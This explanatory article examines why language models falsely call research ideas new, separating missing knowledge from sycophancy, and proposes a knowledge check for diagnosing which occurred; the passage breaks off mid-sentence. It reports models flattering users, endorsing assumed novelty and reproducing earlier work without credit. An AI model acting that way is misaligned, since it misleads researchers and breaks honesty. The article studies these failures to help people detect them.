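# Flattery and missing knowledge as causes of false novelty claims by language models

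## What a novelty verdict involves and where it can fail

Large language models now routinely judge whether ideas are new. Scientists ask them before starting a project, amateurs ask them about their own theories, and programs that generate research ideas use them to sort those ideas. A novelty verdict is a model's statement or score of how new an idea is. One common error is to call an idea new when somebody has already made it public.

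Suppose a researcher devises a way of testing AI systems for hidden goals, describes it to a chatbot and asks whether the idea is new. The chatbot says it is and adds a paragraph on how it differs from existing methods. The researcher later learns from a reviewer that a member of the web forum LessWrong had posted the same test under another name two years earlier.

At least three things could have produced that answer. The model may not have known what the post said, because it retained little of it from training and no search found it. It may have said yes because the researcher plainly hoped for that answer. Or it may have known what the post said but misjudged the overlap, as it would have for anyone who asked.

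Earlier work means anything already public that contains all or part of the idea, such as a paper, a preprint (a paper its authors put online before peer review), a thesis or a forum post. The closest precursor is the piece of earlier work that overlaps most with the idea, in this case the LessWrong post.

### What counts as new

According to the literature reviewed in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), an idea can be new in three ways. It can introduce an element of knowledge that nobody had before, combine known elements in a way that nobody has tried, or apply a known method in a new setting. For example, a statistical test that nobody had devised would be a new element. Running two familiar tests in sequence might be a new combination, and chatbots might be a new setting for a test used in crop trials.

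Most people would credit some ideas with more novelty than others, so novelty is easier to grade on a scale than to affirm or deny. Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 scored research ideas, around a five-point rubric. The ideas come from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and the scores come from the conference's human reviewers.

| Score | Degree | What it means |
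|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not novel | Earlier work already has every aspect of the idea |
| 2 | Marginally novel | A minor variation on existing work |
| 3 | Somewhat novel | The parts exist, but the idea may join them in a new way, use them in a new context or add an incremental improvement |
| 4 | Novel | Adds aspects that existing work lacks |
| 5 | Highly novel | Absent from existing work, and may open up new directions of research |

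The top score combines novelty relative to earlier work with a forecast of influence, because it depends on whether an idea will open up new directions. The middle of the scale matters more in practice. In RINoBench, 1,138 of the 1,381 ideas (82%) have a score of 2, 3 or 4. A plain yes or no is not a good answer to whether ideas like these are new.

A yes-or-no verdict therefore needs a cutoff, and researchers set it in different places. An idea that combines two known methods in a fairly obvious but unpublished way gets about a 3 on the rubric. The same idea is novel by the definition in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), which requires an idea to differ in purpose, mechanism or evaluation from every paper that a search returns, or to combine these in a unique way or apply them in a new field.

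*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) studies LLM judges, which are language models that people use to score or rank ideas. Its instructions require the judge to decide whether an idea is novel enough for a top AI conference and to give no credit for trivial innovation. Under these instructions, a straightforward combination of known methods can be original in some respect and still fail. This standard is defensible, and so are others, but a researcher who types "is this new?" into a chatbot hasn't chosen one, so the model has to pick, usually without stating which it used.

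Sternlicht and colleagues also have judges compare two ideas and pick the more novel one. This avoids having to set a threshold for what counts as novel, but it doesn't show whether either idea is new.

Human experts also have trouble judging novelty. In a preliminary study by Shahid and colleagues, two of the researchers rated 51 ideas, 46 of them machine-generated, as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because they sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field as well as the papers in front of them, and partly because they had different ideas of where "moderately novel" ended.

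They then tightened the rules, allowing only two categories and only the supplied papers as evidence, and kappa rose to 0.68. The rise was small, and two thirds of the ideas in the second round were new, so it is weak evidence that the tighter rules helped. The eight remaining disagreements are more informative. In four, one rater had overlooked a detail in a paper, in two the raters differed over whether a subtle contribution counted, and two came with no explanation.

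Conference reviewers disagree on a larger scale. Schopf and Färber began with 6,410 submissions and dropped every one whose novelty scores differed by more than a point, leaving 3,535. The 45% they dropped somewhat overstates the disagreement between reviewers, because each reviewer scored technical and empirical novelty separately and the filter also removed papers where those two scores differed. Even so, a model's verdict can conflict with one expert's opinion without being wrong. A verdict that an idea is new is most clearly false when an earlier work contains the whole idea.

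### Four steps to a verdict

Checking whether an idea is new involves recalling earlier work, searching for more, comparing that work with the idea, and reporting the result. A chatbot that answers without a web search skips the second step, and its answer may not mention this.

Recall depends on trained-in knowledge, meaning what a model can state without looking anything up. This knowledge thins out at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Sternlicht and colleagues chose six judges whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline, so that it would not include the ideas under test. They acknowledge that an idea could still have entered the training data through an early preprint. The early cutoff also leaves the judges without information about other work from the same months, which a human reviewer might have.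 A model may also fail to recall work from before its cutoff. For example, it may retain very little of a forum post that a few dozen people read, even if the post was in its training data.

Retrieval can make up for this by searching for documents and giving them to the model before it answers. In one experiment, Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judge five abstracts of related work, which they found with queries aimed at the idea's main contributions. Retrieval depends on a good query, though. Shahid and colleagues note that several earlier systems search for keywords taken from the idea, so they can miss a paper that makes the same point in other words. Such a search could easily miss the LessWrong post in the example, which uses a different name for the same test.

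A search can also miss prior work because the database doesn't cover the place where it appeared, however good the query is. The compiler of the database of AI safety papers described in the forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* was still working out how to add LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs.

The scoring formula in *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-generated research ideas, makes the effect of a failed search easy to calculate. A language model first gives its own estimate of novelty, *s*₀. A program then looks up related papers in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic literature, measures how similar they are to the idea, and converts the similarity into a second novelty score, *s*_sim. The final score is

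*s*_final = 0.7 × *s*_sim + 0.3 × *s*₀

Suppose a model initially gives an idea a novelty score of 0.9, where 1 means entirely new, but the idea has a near-identical precursor. (The scores are invented.) If the search finds the precursor, *s*_sim, which has a weight of 0.7 in the final score, might be 0.2, and the final score is 0.41. If the search misses it and returns only loosely related papers, *s*_sim might be 0.9, and the final score is also 0.9.

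In the comparison step, the model decides how much the idea's overlap with earlier work matters. A judging error is a wrong verdict given when the model can see the earlier work and nothing shows what the user wants. RINoBench comes close to testing for this error alone, because it presents each idea with about 25 titles and abstracts of related work and a neutral instruction to score it. The models that Schopf and Färber tested still performed poorly on it. People make the same kind of mistake, as the four overlooked details in the study by Shahid and colleagues show.

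In the last step, the model reports the result of its comparison as a score or a yes or no. Some errors at this step are software faults. Shahid and colleagues describe how AI Scientist, an automated research system, has a model search and compare in rounds, then scans the model's output for a phrase announcing a decision. If the rounds run out without a decision, the system treats the idea as novel. An independent evaluation they cite found that AI Scientist had classed micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard technique for training neural networks, as novel.

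### Where flattery gets in

When a human is in the conversation, the report is also where flattery is most likely to enter. Flattery, or sycophancy, is a model's tendency to side with or praise its user against its own best judgment. A sycophantic model could recall the LessWrong post, recognise the overlap, and still give the researcher the answer they want.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) is a forum user's guide for people whose chatbot has told them they have made an important breakthrough. The typical reader has developed a theory over a long conversation with the chatbot and has never published in the field. The guide recommends taking the work to a different model on a fresh account without revealing whose it is, because models often validate a project that the user presents as their own. This claim is based on eggsyntax's experience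 with such cases rather than measured rates, but it fits the idea that the verdict depends partly on who seems to be asking.

Flattery can also begin before the model writes its report. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy includes less obvious behaviour than open agreement, such as leaving out a correction or building on a user's assumption without examining it. They write about chatbots in general, but the argument applies directly to novelty. A researcher who asks for help "positioning my new method against the literature" has already assumed that the method is new. A model that accepts this assumption will tend to search for methods to contrast with the new one, when it should be looking for the same method under another name. It may then go through the results looking for differences. Its report may accurately describe what it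 found, even though flattery has already biased the search.

### Why the cause matters

If the model lacked the post, the researcher needs a better search that covers forums and tries other vocabulary. If the model was going along with its user, the remedy is a neutral prompt that does not reveal who had the idea or what answer the asker hopes for. Neither remedy helps much with a judging error, so somebody has to read the closest precursor and compare it with the idea by hand.

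Applying the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing. If a researcher suspects flattery and asks again neutrally, a model that has no knowledge of the earlier post will repeat its false claim that the idea is new. The researcher will probably trust the claim more the second time, having ruled out the only cause they thought of. If the cause is flattery, a wider search may find the post but change little, because the model can present it as a related but different approach.

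The wording of the answer is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Lavish compliments are a warning sign, but a model can also pay them to an idea that really is new, or deliver a sycophantic verdict in a dry tone. Well-argued reasons are also weak evidence that a verdict is correct. In RINoBench, the models' justifications used largely the same arguments as the human reviewers', but their scores were still inaccurate. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog about AI tools that search the web and compile reports, observed that checking the references will catch most invented claims but cannot easily reveal what the searches missed. A report on the hidden-goals test could cite twenty real papers accurately and still omit the one post that mattered.

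Some good advice addresses both flattery and missing knowledge at once. A commenter under *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* recommends asking "Is there prior art here?" instead of "Is this novel?", and using a tool that runs long web searches. The commenter reasons that models readily agree that something is novel but tend not to report that a search found nothing, so an empty result is more informative than a yes. This is sensible for anyone who only wants to know about one idea. But the advice changes the question and the search together, so if the verdict flips, the researcher cannot tell whether the first answer was wrong because the model didn't know about the earlier work or because it was flattering them, and will not know which problem to fix before asking about the next idea.

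## Checking whether the model knew the earlier work

When a model wrongly calls an idea new, a researcher can check whether the model learned about the earlier work in training. The work may have been too recent or too obscure. The model may also have learned about it under another name, or may reproduce the idea without having retained its source. A few well-chosen questions can often distinguish these cases, though the answers are easier to interpret with some sense of how common each case is.

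### Work newer than the model

The cutoff is the easiest thing to check, because developers publish it. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, lists the cutoffs of eight recent models. They range from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 30 April 2026. A preprint from January 2026 came out after the Alibaba model's cutoff but before the other two. Without web search, the three models could therefore disagree about whether the same idea is new, even if none of them is flattering the user.

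Dating the earlier work takes more care, because a journal article from July 2026 may have appeared on a preprint server a year earlier. *BioStudyBench* dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule removed 95 candidate papers that had earlier preprints.

Models seem to know very little about work from after their cutoffs. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, tested five models on ten papers each, all from after 1 January 2026, and no model identified or described any of them. But ten papers per model is a small sample. A model that knew one in ten such papers would still fail on all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

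Researchers cannot recreate an older model's ignorance by telling a newer model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Earlier studies cited in *BioStudyBench* reported that models given this instruction still use the later knowledge, so *BioStudyBench* uses papers that are newer than the models. To find out what a model could have known, researchers have to question that model.

How well a model recalls work from before its training cutoff depends partly on how much people have written about the topic and how often they cite the work.

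### Work that few people cite

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, on which the scholarly index OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, on which it lists 32. An automated service looked up each of the 8,913 references the models returned and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Each reference's score, from 0 to 1, combines the accuracy of these details with the paper's relevance to the topic.

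For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly follow this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of about 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural school dropout. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, so its predictions for any one model are only rough.

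The same pattern holds within topics. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recalled had a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, and 589 after another developer trained that version further. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, also found that accuracy rises with citation count, and that models reproduce a paper's details almost word for word once it has more than about 1,000 citations. Very few of the papers and posts that someone might unknowingly repeat have that many citations.

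Larger models do better but still have gaps. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 overall. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.85 overall, with 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. The low score is from one topic, though, and this model's scores hardly rose with topic size across all 24 topics. Newer models may recall more.

These results probably overstate how well a model would do on a suspected precursor. The models in this experiment could choose which ten papers to name, and presumably chose ones they knew well, whereas a researcher needs to know about one particular paper. Smith and colleagues also warn that training data may contain references more often than other kinds of facts. A forum post that no bibliography lists is likely to fare worse than a paper. (Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other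 four authors tested it against human ratings, and it never passed an invented reference as real.)

### Familiar work under another name

A model may also know a paper but fail to recognise its content in different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found many cases of earlier work reworded in AI-written research documents. They asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that each document was copied and to look for the source.

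The experts examined 50 documents. Ten were papers by AI Scientist, the automated research system, and four were proposals that an earlier study had published as examples. For the other 36, the experts named twelve topics they knew well, and a pipeline built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five proposals on each, of which the experts assessed three. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step), with 4 for a method that takes a significant portion from two or three papers without credit. They considered only papers from before Claude's April 2024 cutoff. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors about every score of 4 or 5.

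The source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were copied, seven of them with a score of 5. The experts claimed that six more were copied, but those source authors could not be reached. Including these six would bring the share to 36%. The 12 confirmed cases included three of the ten AI Scientist papers and two of the four published examples.

Gupta and Pruthi regard their figures as a lower bound, because the experts had limited time to search. But people asked to find copying may overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study didn't put human-written proposals through the same search, so it doesn't show whether AI systems copy more than people do.

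One published example, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matches component by component a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but uses different terms. For instance, it calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers judging novelty and feasibility in the earlier study had not noticed the match, which Lin and colleagues confirmed.

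To find out whether software would do better, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 papers as a disguised proposal. They then tested whether two models could detect the copying with different amounts of help.

| What the model had besides the proposal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained-in knowledge only) | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| Results from searching Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
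| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, found none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the percentages measure how often each method caught copying, not how often it would wrongly flag an original idea as copied. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

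Giving models the source paper made a very large difference, so most of their failures from memory were not comparison errors. But the test cannot show whether a model had forgotten the paper or remembered it and failed to connect it with the proposal. Telling these apart requires asking the model about the paper itself.

### Ideas that have lost their source

A model can also retain an idea without its source. It may then offer the idea to a user without identifying it as published, and the user may not recognise it either. The researcher with the hidden-goals test might have got part of the idea from a chatbot whose training data included the LessWrong post.

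A Google DeepMind project shows how hard it is to establish whether a model knew the earlier work. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. "Open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none. The label was known to be unreliable, since OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten such problems.

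Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 responses as possibly correct. Human graders reached a firm verdict on 200 of these and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In the first version of the paper, five of the 13 were seemingly new and eight had been solved before. In the latest version, four are seemingly new and nine had been solved before. Two of the four solve a whole problem, and the other two each solve one part of a problem.

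For five of the nine old results, Aletheia found and cited a published solution to a problem that the database listed as open. Its answer to problem 333, for example, retraced an argument from a paper by Erdős and Newman and cited that paper in the last line.

Feng and colleagues call the other four independent rediscoveries. Aletheia produced a solution without citing an earlier one, and people later found an equivalent solution elsewhere. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not looked up the answer. The answer could still have come from training data, which they could not determine from the logs. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

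Dates can sometimes rule out a source. Aletheia's solution to Problem 935, which was reclassified from new to old, used the same construction as a comment that the mathematician Wouter van Doorn had posted on a related problem on 20 November 2025. The comment appeared after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, and Aletheia had not opened the page, so it must have found the construction some other way. It may still have relied on older work, since the argument is at the level of a graduate exercise and well known to experts.

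By contrast, Aletheia probably knew the earlier solution to Problem 1089. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved the problem in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia never mentions this paper in its reasoning, but it refers many times to the sequel, whose bibliographic details are nearly the same. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of subconscious plagiarism.

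For one of the other two problems, the earlier work was a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. For the other, it was a 2014 blog post that solved most of the problem. Both are old enough to have been in the training data, so Aletheia may have reproduced them or worked the answers out itself.

At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. The number fell to four as they and others found more of the earlier literature, and no result was dropped because of a mathematical error. The literature search was the longest and hardest part of the project. Feng and colleagues say four is an upper bound.

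A model can arrive at an earlier paper's idea by itself, so a match between the two is not always evidence of memory. For each of 643 published papers, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave seven models the titles and abstracts of the paper's references, but not the paper itself, and asked for five hypotheses. LLM judges then decided which hypotheses matched the paper's actual idea. The best single model's hypotheses matched 13.3% of the time. When four models reviewed and ranked one another's proposals, 36.0% of the selected hypotheses matched.

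That rate was still 31.1% on the 236 papers that appeared after the cutoffs of all the models in the study. The models can't have memorised those papers, so they must have reached the ideas from the background literature. The exact rates are less certain because the judges disagreed substantially about the hypotheses that came out of the ranking.

### The knowledge check

A researcher who has found a possible precursor can test whether the model knows it by asking four questions. They should go to the same version of the model that gave the verdict, with web search and memory of past chats switched off. Each question needs a fresh session, because the title in one question would give away the answer to another. For the hidden-goals test, the questions might be:

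1. *Who has worked on the problem?* "Who has proposed ways of testing AI systems for hidden goals, and what did they propose?" This doesn't mention the researcher's idea.
2. *Does the model know a work that fits this description?* "Is there a paper or post that proposes the following test? If you don't know of one, say so." The description should leave out the title and author. It is worth asking twice, once in the researcher's terms and once in the post's.
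3. *Does the model know the title?* "Do you know a LessWrong post called …?"
4. *What does the work claim?* "What is the main claim of the LessWrong post called …, and how does its test work?"

Prompts that leave a model no way to say "I don't know" encourage it to make up plausible references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used such a prompt, which required a formatted list of references with no explanation.

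Asking the same questions about two other titles makes the answers easier to interpret. The first is a famous paper from the same field. If the model cannot describe that either, something is probably wrong with the setup or the wording. The second is an invented title in the style of the real one. If the model confidently describes a post that doesn't exist, its description of the real one is weak evidence that it knew the work. Answers vary from run to run, so each question should be asked several times.

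The pattern of answers suggests what went wrong.

| The model's answers | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| Names the precursor in answer to question 1 and describes it correctly | It knew the work and could easily recall it, so the false verdict probably has another cause |
| Misses it in question 1 but identifies it from either description | It knows the work but needs a specific prompt to recall it |
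| Identifies it from the post's terms but not the researcher's | It knows the work under another name |
| Identifies it only by title but describes it correctly | It has retained the content but is unlikely to recall it when asked about the idea |
| Recognises the title but cannot describe the content | It knows too little to compare the work with the idea |
| Never recognises it | The work is probably too new or too obscure |
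| Proposes the idea itself in answer to question 1, without a source | It may have lost the source or worked the idea out, and a precursor newer than the cutoff makes the second more likely |

In every case except the first, the researcher should give the model the earlier work before asking for another verdict. If the model identifies the post only when asked in the post's own terms, the researcher also learns which words to search for.

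A failed check does not rule out flattery. The model could not have judged on good grounds, from memory, whether the idea was new, but it might have called the idea new to please its user even if it had known about the earlier work.

### How the check can mislead

Models sometimes invent references, so a work that the model names in answer to the first two questions may not exist. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the checking service could not verify 13% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 42% of those from the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 8B, another small model, listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia, a larger system, had also made up publication details for a paper that was still unpublished.

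However, mistakes in a reference don't prove that the model didn't know the work. For one Erdős problem, Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem by Pach and Sharir that the team could not find. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents, and the proof worked once the team corrected them. A researcher should look for real papers with similar authors or titles before treating a reference as invented. A model that gets the main claim right but the year wrong still counts as knowing the work.

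The opposite mistake is to deny that a real work exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) asked twelve models to judge from memory whether references were real. Most of the real ones were machine learning conference papers from 2021 to 2023, so publication after a model's training cutoff explains few of the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 70% of the real references fake, GPT-5.1 41% and Claude Opus 4.7 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only 5%, but it missed more than half of the fakes.

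Most models were especially likely to wrongly reject papers from after their cutoffs. Reminding them of the cutoff reduced these errors, mainly because the models then declined to answer. Asking a model to spot fakes may make it more suspicious than asking what it knows, so a knowledge check could produce fewer of these errors. Still, if a model says that the LessWrong post doesn't exist, the researcher should conclude only that the model didn't recognise it.

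A model can also appear to know a work when it knows only the title, because titles often reveal the main claim. Anyone could guess roughly what a post called "Testing language models for hidden goals" says. Question 4 should therefore ask for something the title does not reveal, such as what the authors compared their test with or where it failed. Even a detailed answer may describe another paper, since *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that models mix up the details of papers on similar subjects.

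The hardest result to interpret is a correct description of the precursor from a model that called the idea new. The model evidently knew the precursor, so it may have been flattering the researcher, but the original question may also not have prompted it to recall the precursor, especially if the question used different terms. To investigate, the researcher can present the model's description alongside the idea in a fresh session, without revealing whose idea it is, and ask whether they differ. If the model still finds no overlap, the problem is probably a judging error. If it recognises the overlap, then either it failed to recall the precursor when it gave the original verdict, or it recalled the precursor and told the researcher what they wanted to hear.

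## Checking whether the model was agreeing with its user

The knowledge check may not show whether the model failed to recall the LessWrong post or told the researcher what they wanted to hear. Testing whether the researcher's interest in the idea affected the answer requires changing that interest, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Knowing why a model would side with its user, and how often current models do, makes the results easier to interpret.

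### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot using human ratings. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score highly with the preference model. If raters tend to pick responses that agree with the person asking, the chatbot will learn to agree.

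Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in rating data that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which fitted the user's views better. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

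P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature than response B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ is again the logistic function. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful responses.

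Newer evidence suggests that human raters are less to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so a study has to establish whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They graded responses in the Anthropic data and two other sets of human ratings, and calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of responses. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries. In all three, the two responses most often tied on agreeableness.

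The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid claims about the user's own actions and work, it was 15.1 points in the Anthropic data, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. For unverifiable claims of this kind, it was 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5. A chatbot trained on the first two datasets might therefore learn to endorse what users say about their own work, partly because the users in the data were often right.

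Some developers replace human raters with LLM judges, which can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the emphasised values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows a possible cause of sycophancy, but not that it affects any commercial chatbot.

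In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They asked about each text first without giving any opinion, then again after adding that the user really liked it, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The chatbots commented more favourably on texts the user liked or had written, and less favourably on texts the user disliked.

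This measure counts how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much. It still matters for novelty verdicts, because saying "I wrote this" was enough to make the feedback more positive, even though it gave the model no opinion to repeat.

The same chatbots also went along with mistakes in users' requests. Sharma and colleagues asked them to analyse famous poems under the wrong poet's name, using only poems that each chatbot could attribute correctly when asked. The chatbots often analysed the poem without correcting the name. A researcher who asks for help with "my new method" is making a similar request, because the wording assumes that the method is new.

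Recent models differ too much to say in general whether chatbots still do this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with an added statement endorsing an answer the model would not otherwise have chosen. When the statement came from the user, Sonnet 5 adopted the answer 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%. On half of the questions, the model had first been wrong and the user supplied the right answer, so these are not error rates.

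When a source that the prompt described as trustworthy made the same suggestion as the user, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. A researcher who switches from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 may get a more independent verdict, but may also find it harder to persuade the model that a precursor exists.

### Agreement and praise

A chatbot that rarely adopts its user's errors may still shower the user with compliments. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define three behaviours:

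- *Sycophantic agreement*: the model repeats the user's claim although the claim is wrong and the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt.
- *Genuine agreement*: the model repeats the user's claim and the claim is right.
- *Sycophantic praise*: the model pays the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is right.

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that knows the answer is 6 replies "You are brilliant. It's 5", the reply is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. Agreement is sycophantic only if the model knows the claim is false. A model that has never learned about the LessWrong post cannot sycophantically agree that the test is new, so it makes sense to do the knowledge check first.

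To find out whether these are one behaviour or several, Vennemeyer and colleagues examined the internal computations of open models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the team averaged these numbers over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that didn't. The result is a direction. If the model uses that direction, moving its numbers along it should produce more of the behaviour. The examples were arithmetic problems and simple facts, with compliments added to some of the responses.

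In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose to a moderate level after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement throughout.

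Vennemeyer and colleagues then pushed the models along each direction. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the behaviour they targeted, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in parentheses.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.63 (1.02) | 8.67 (0.40) | 9.34 (0.42) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.40 (1.51) | 4.13 (0.24) | 3.86 (0.00) |
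| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.09 (0.55) | 7.55 (2.20) | 38.75 (7.89) |

So researchers can change one of these behaviours while mostly leaving the others alone. The separation was weaker but still present on TruthfulQA, a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, where an intervention on sycophantic agreement in Qwen3 30B changed it at least 4.5 times as much as any of the other behaviours. The evidence on praise is thinner, because the researchers wrote the compliments themselves and had no realistic test of flattery to check the result against.

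"What a novel idea" can be praise, agreement or both, depending on what the user said. If a researcher wrote "I don't think anyone has tried this", the model is repeating the researcher's claim. If the researcher only described a test and asked for help with the statistics, there was no claim to repeat, and the phrase is a compliment, even though "novel" is a factual word. The rest of the answer usually shows how seriously to take the phrase.

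| Reply to a researcher who believes the test is new | Praise | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "What a novel idea! A LessWrong post proposed almost the same test." | Yes | No |
| "I know of no earlier work, so it does appear to be new." | No | Yes |
| "What a novel idea! Nobody has looked for hidden goals this way." | Yes | Yes |

The first reply is gushing and contradicts itself, but it gives the researcher the information they need. The second sounds like a sober assessment but is false. If flattery and false novelty claims are as separate as the experiments suggest, a developer could stop a chatbot from complimenting users without making its novelty verdicts more accurate.

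Compliments on originality are a poor guide to originality. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how much praise four models gave and how much the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's likely ability. Praise for insight, which includes originality and sophistication, was the most common kind and the most often excessive. The amount of praise hardly tracked merit. From the least to the most praiseworthy tenth of cases, the praise GPT-5.4 should have given rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on the researchers' scale, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

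Excessive praise was rare on questions with clear answers and common where quality was a matter of interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 1.3% of answers to economics questions and 41.9% of answers about moral dilemmas. Judging novelty is probably closer to the second case, since there is no answer key. The scale depends on the researchers' judgments of what counts as excessive, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed only moderately with the researchers (an average kappa of 0.454).

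### When a change of answer is justified

A researcher may find that the model calls the test new only when the user says "I think this is new." This could be flattery, but it could also be a reasonable response to evidence. When someone who has worked in a field for ten years says they have never come across an idea, the model has a reason to think the idea is rare.

Li, Barry and colleagues, who argue for a broad definition of sycophancy, count a response as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the response moved towards the cue, and the move made the response less sound, for example by dropping a correction or overstating certainty. A model that changes its answer because it received good evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. The hard part is deciding how much change the evidence justified.

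Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, approach this with probability theory. They ask a model how likely a claim *X* is, how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to assign to *X* once it has seen the evidence:

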